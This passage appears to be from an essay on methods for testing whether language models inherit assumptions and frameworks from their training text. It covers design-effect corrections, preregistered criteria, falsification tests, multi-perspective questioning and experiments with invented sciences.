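The tester must also avoid treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent evidence. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is how strongly answers to the same prompt resemble one another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, gives a sobering example. Its 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, with a *ρ* of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

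With the same *ρ*, 20 replies to each of ten prompts would carry only as much information as 47 independent answers, while five replies to each of 40 prompts would carry as much as 119. In the low-mood example, finding all five assumptions in 80 answers instead of the expected 66 would look like clear evidence that the assumptions are not independent if every answer counted separately. With only ten prompts, that difference would be well within the range of chance. A tester can also account for repeated replies by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters here because testing 20 denial effects at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average if none of the effects were real.

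The tester should fix the criteria before collecting any answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė completed their analysis plan before sending any prompts, and listed the two measures they added later. For the low-mood example, a plan might require all five assumptions to appear together in at least 113 answers, which is halfway between 66 and 160. It might also require most denials to move at least two other assumptions by ten points. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the tester could not adjust them to suit the results.

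The plan should also state what would count against inheritance:

- the assumptions appear together no more often than their separate rates for each prompt imply;
- the model accepts a denial, but the other assumptions move no more than they do after a change of style;
- training on one school's explanations leaves the model's standards of evidence where neutral training leaves them;
- the links between assumptions are no closer to the specialists' text than shuffled links would be;
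- models trained before and after a dated change differ only in the assumption that the field announced it was dropping.

A negative result from matched training would be the strongest evidence against inheritance, because that test depends least on how a prompt is worded. A low joint count would be weaker evidence, since short answers that leave most assumptions unstated could also produce one. If all five results went against inheritance, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model has separate biases, even if it has many of them.

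### Inherited or mistaken?

Where a model's framework came from is a separate question from whether it is correct, so an inherited paradigm may be right. A model that explains the planets by their motion around the Sun has inherited that explanation and also has good reason to use it. A model trained on text from before 1931 that explained similar fossils on two continents by sunken land bridges would have inherited a mistake. A model can also make mistakes that no field taught it.

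Researchers can test whether a model inherited an assumption by changing the training text and seeing whether the model's default changes with it. Testing whether the assumption is mistaken requires evidence from the world, such as a new experiment or a failed prediction. A field's official withdrawal of an assumption can help identify a mistake, but current answer keys may contain the same error as the model.

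Some researchers hope to find mistakes by questioning the model from many angles. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that the probability of a statement in a model's training text is a poor guide to its truth, because writers can repeat a falsehood any number of times, and that a better sign of truth is that a claim stays the same when the perspective changes. Lopez-Paz sketches a procedure but reports no experiments with it. The model proposes several perspectives on a question, answers from each, and extracts what all the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

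The procedure could help a tester identify assumptions that depend on how a question is framed, such as one the model drops as soon as it answers as a debt adviser. But an assumption that survives every perspective could be either a fact or a deeply inherited framework, and the procedure cannot show which. If the model proposed a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a family doctor as its perspectives on low mood, all three might treat it as an illness, and their agreement would look like objectivity. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that different contexts within one model can expose the effects of framing, but not errors that run through its whole training text. Finding those errors requires other models, outside sources or experiments, and other models may have learned from the same text.

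A framework can also be partly right. Lopez-Paz recalls that the nineteenth-century physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel believed in the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. A model trained on Fresnel's work would have inherited both the belief and the equations, and a tester who marked the whole framework as right or wrong would miss that only the equations were correct.

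A stronger version of the objection is that models favour a dominant framework because the evidence in their training text supports it. The tester could check this by varying the evidence and the framework's popularity separately, using four versions of an invented science. In two versions, 80% of the documents would explain events by framework A, and in the other two, its rival B would be the popular framework. Within each pair, the reported measurements would fit A in one version and B in the other. If the model's default framework followed the measurements, the model would have good grounds for its choice, even though it learned those grounds from text. If the default followed the majority in all four versions, the model would have inherited the framework every time, including in the two versions where the majority was right.
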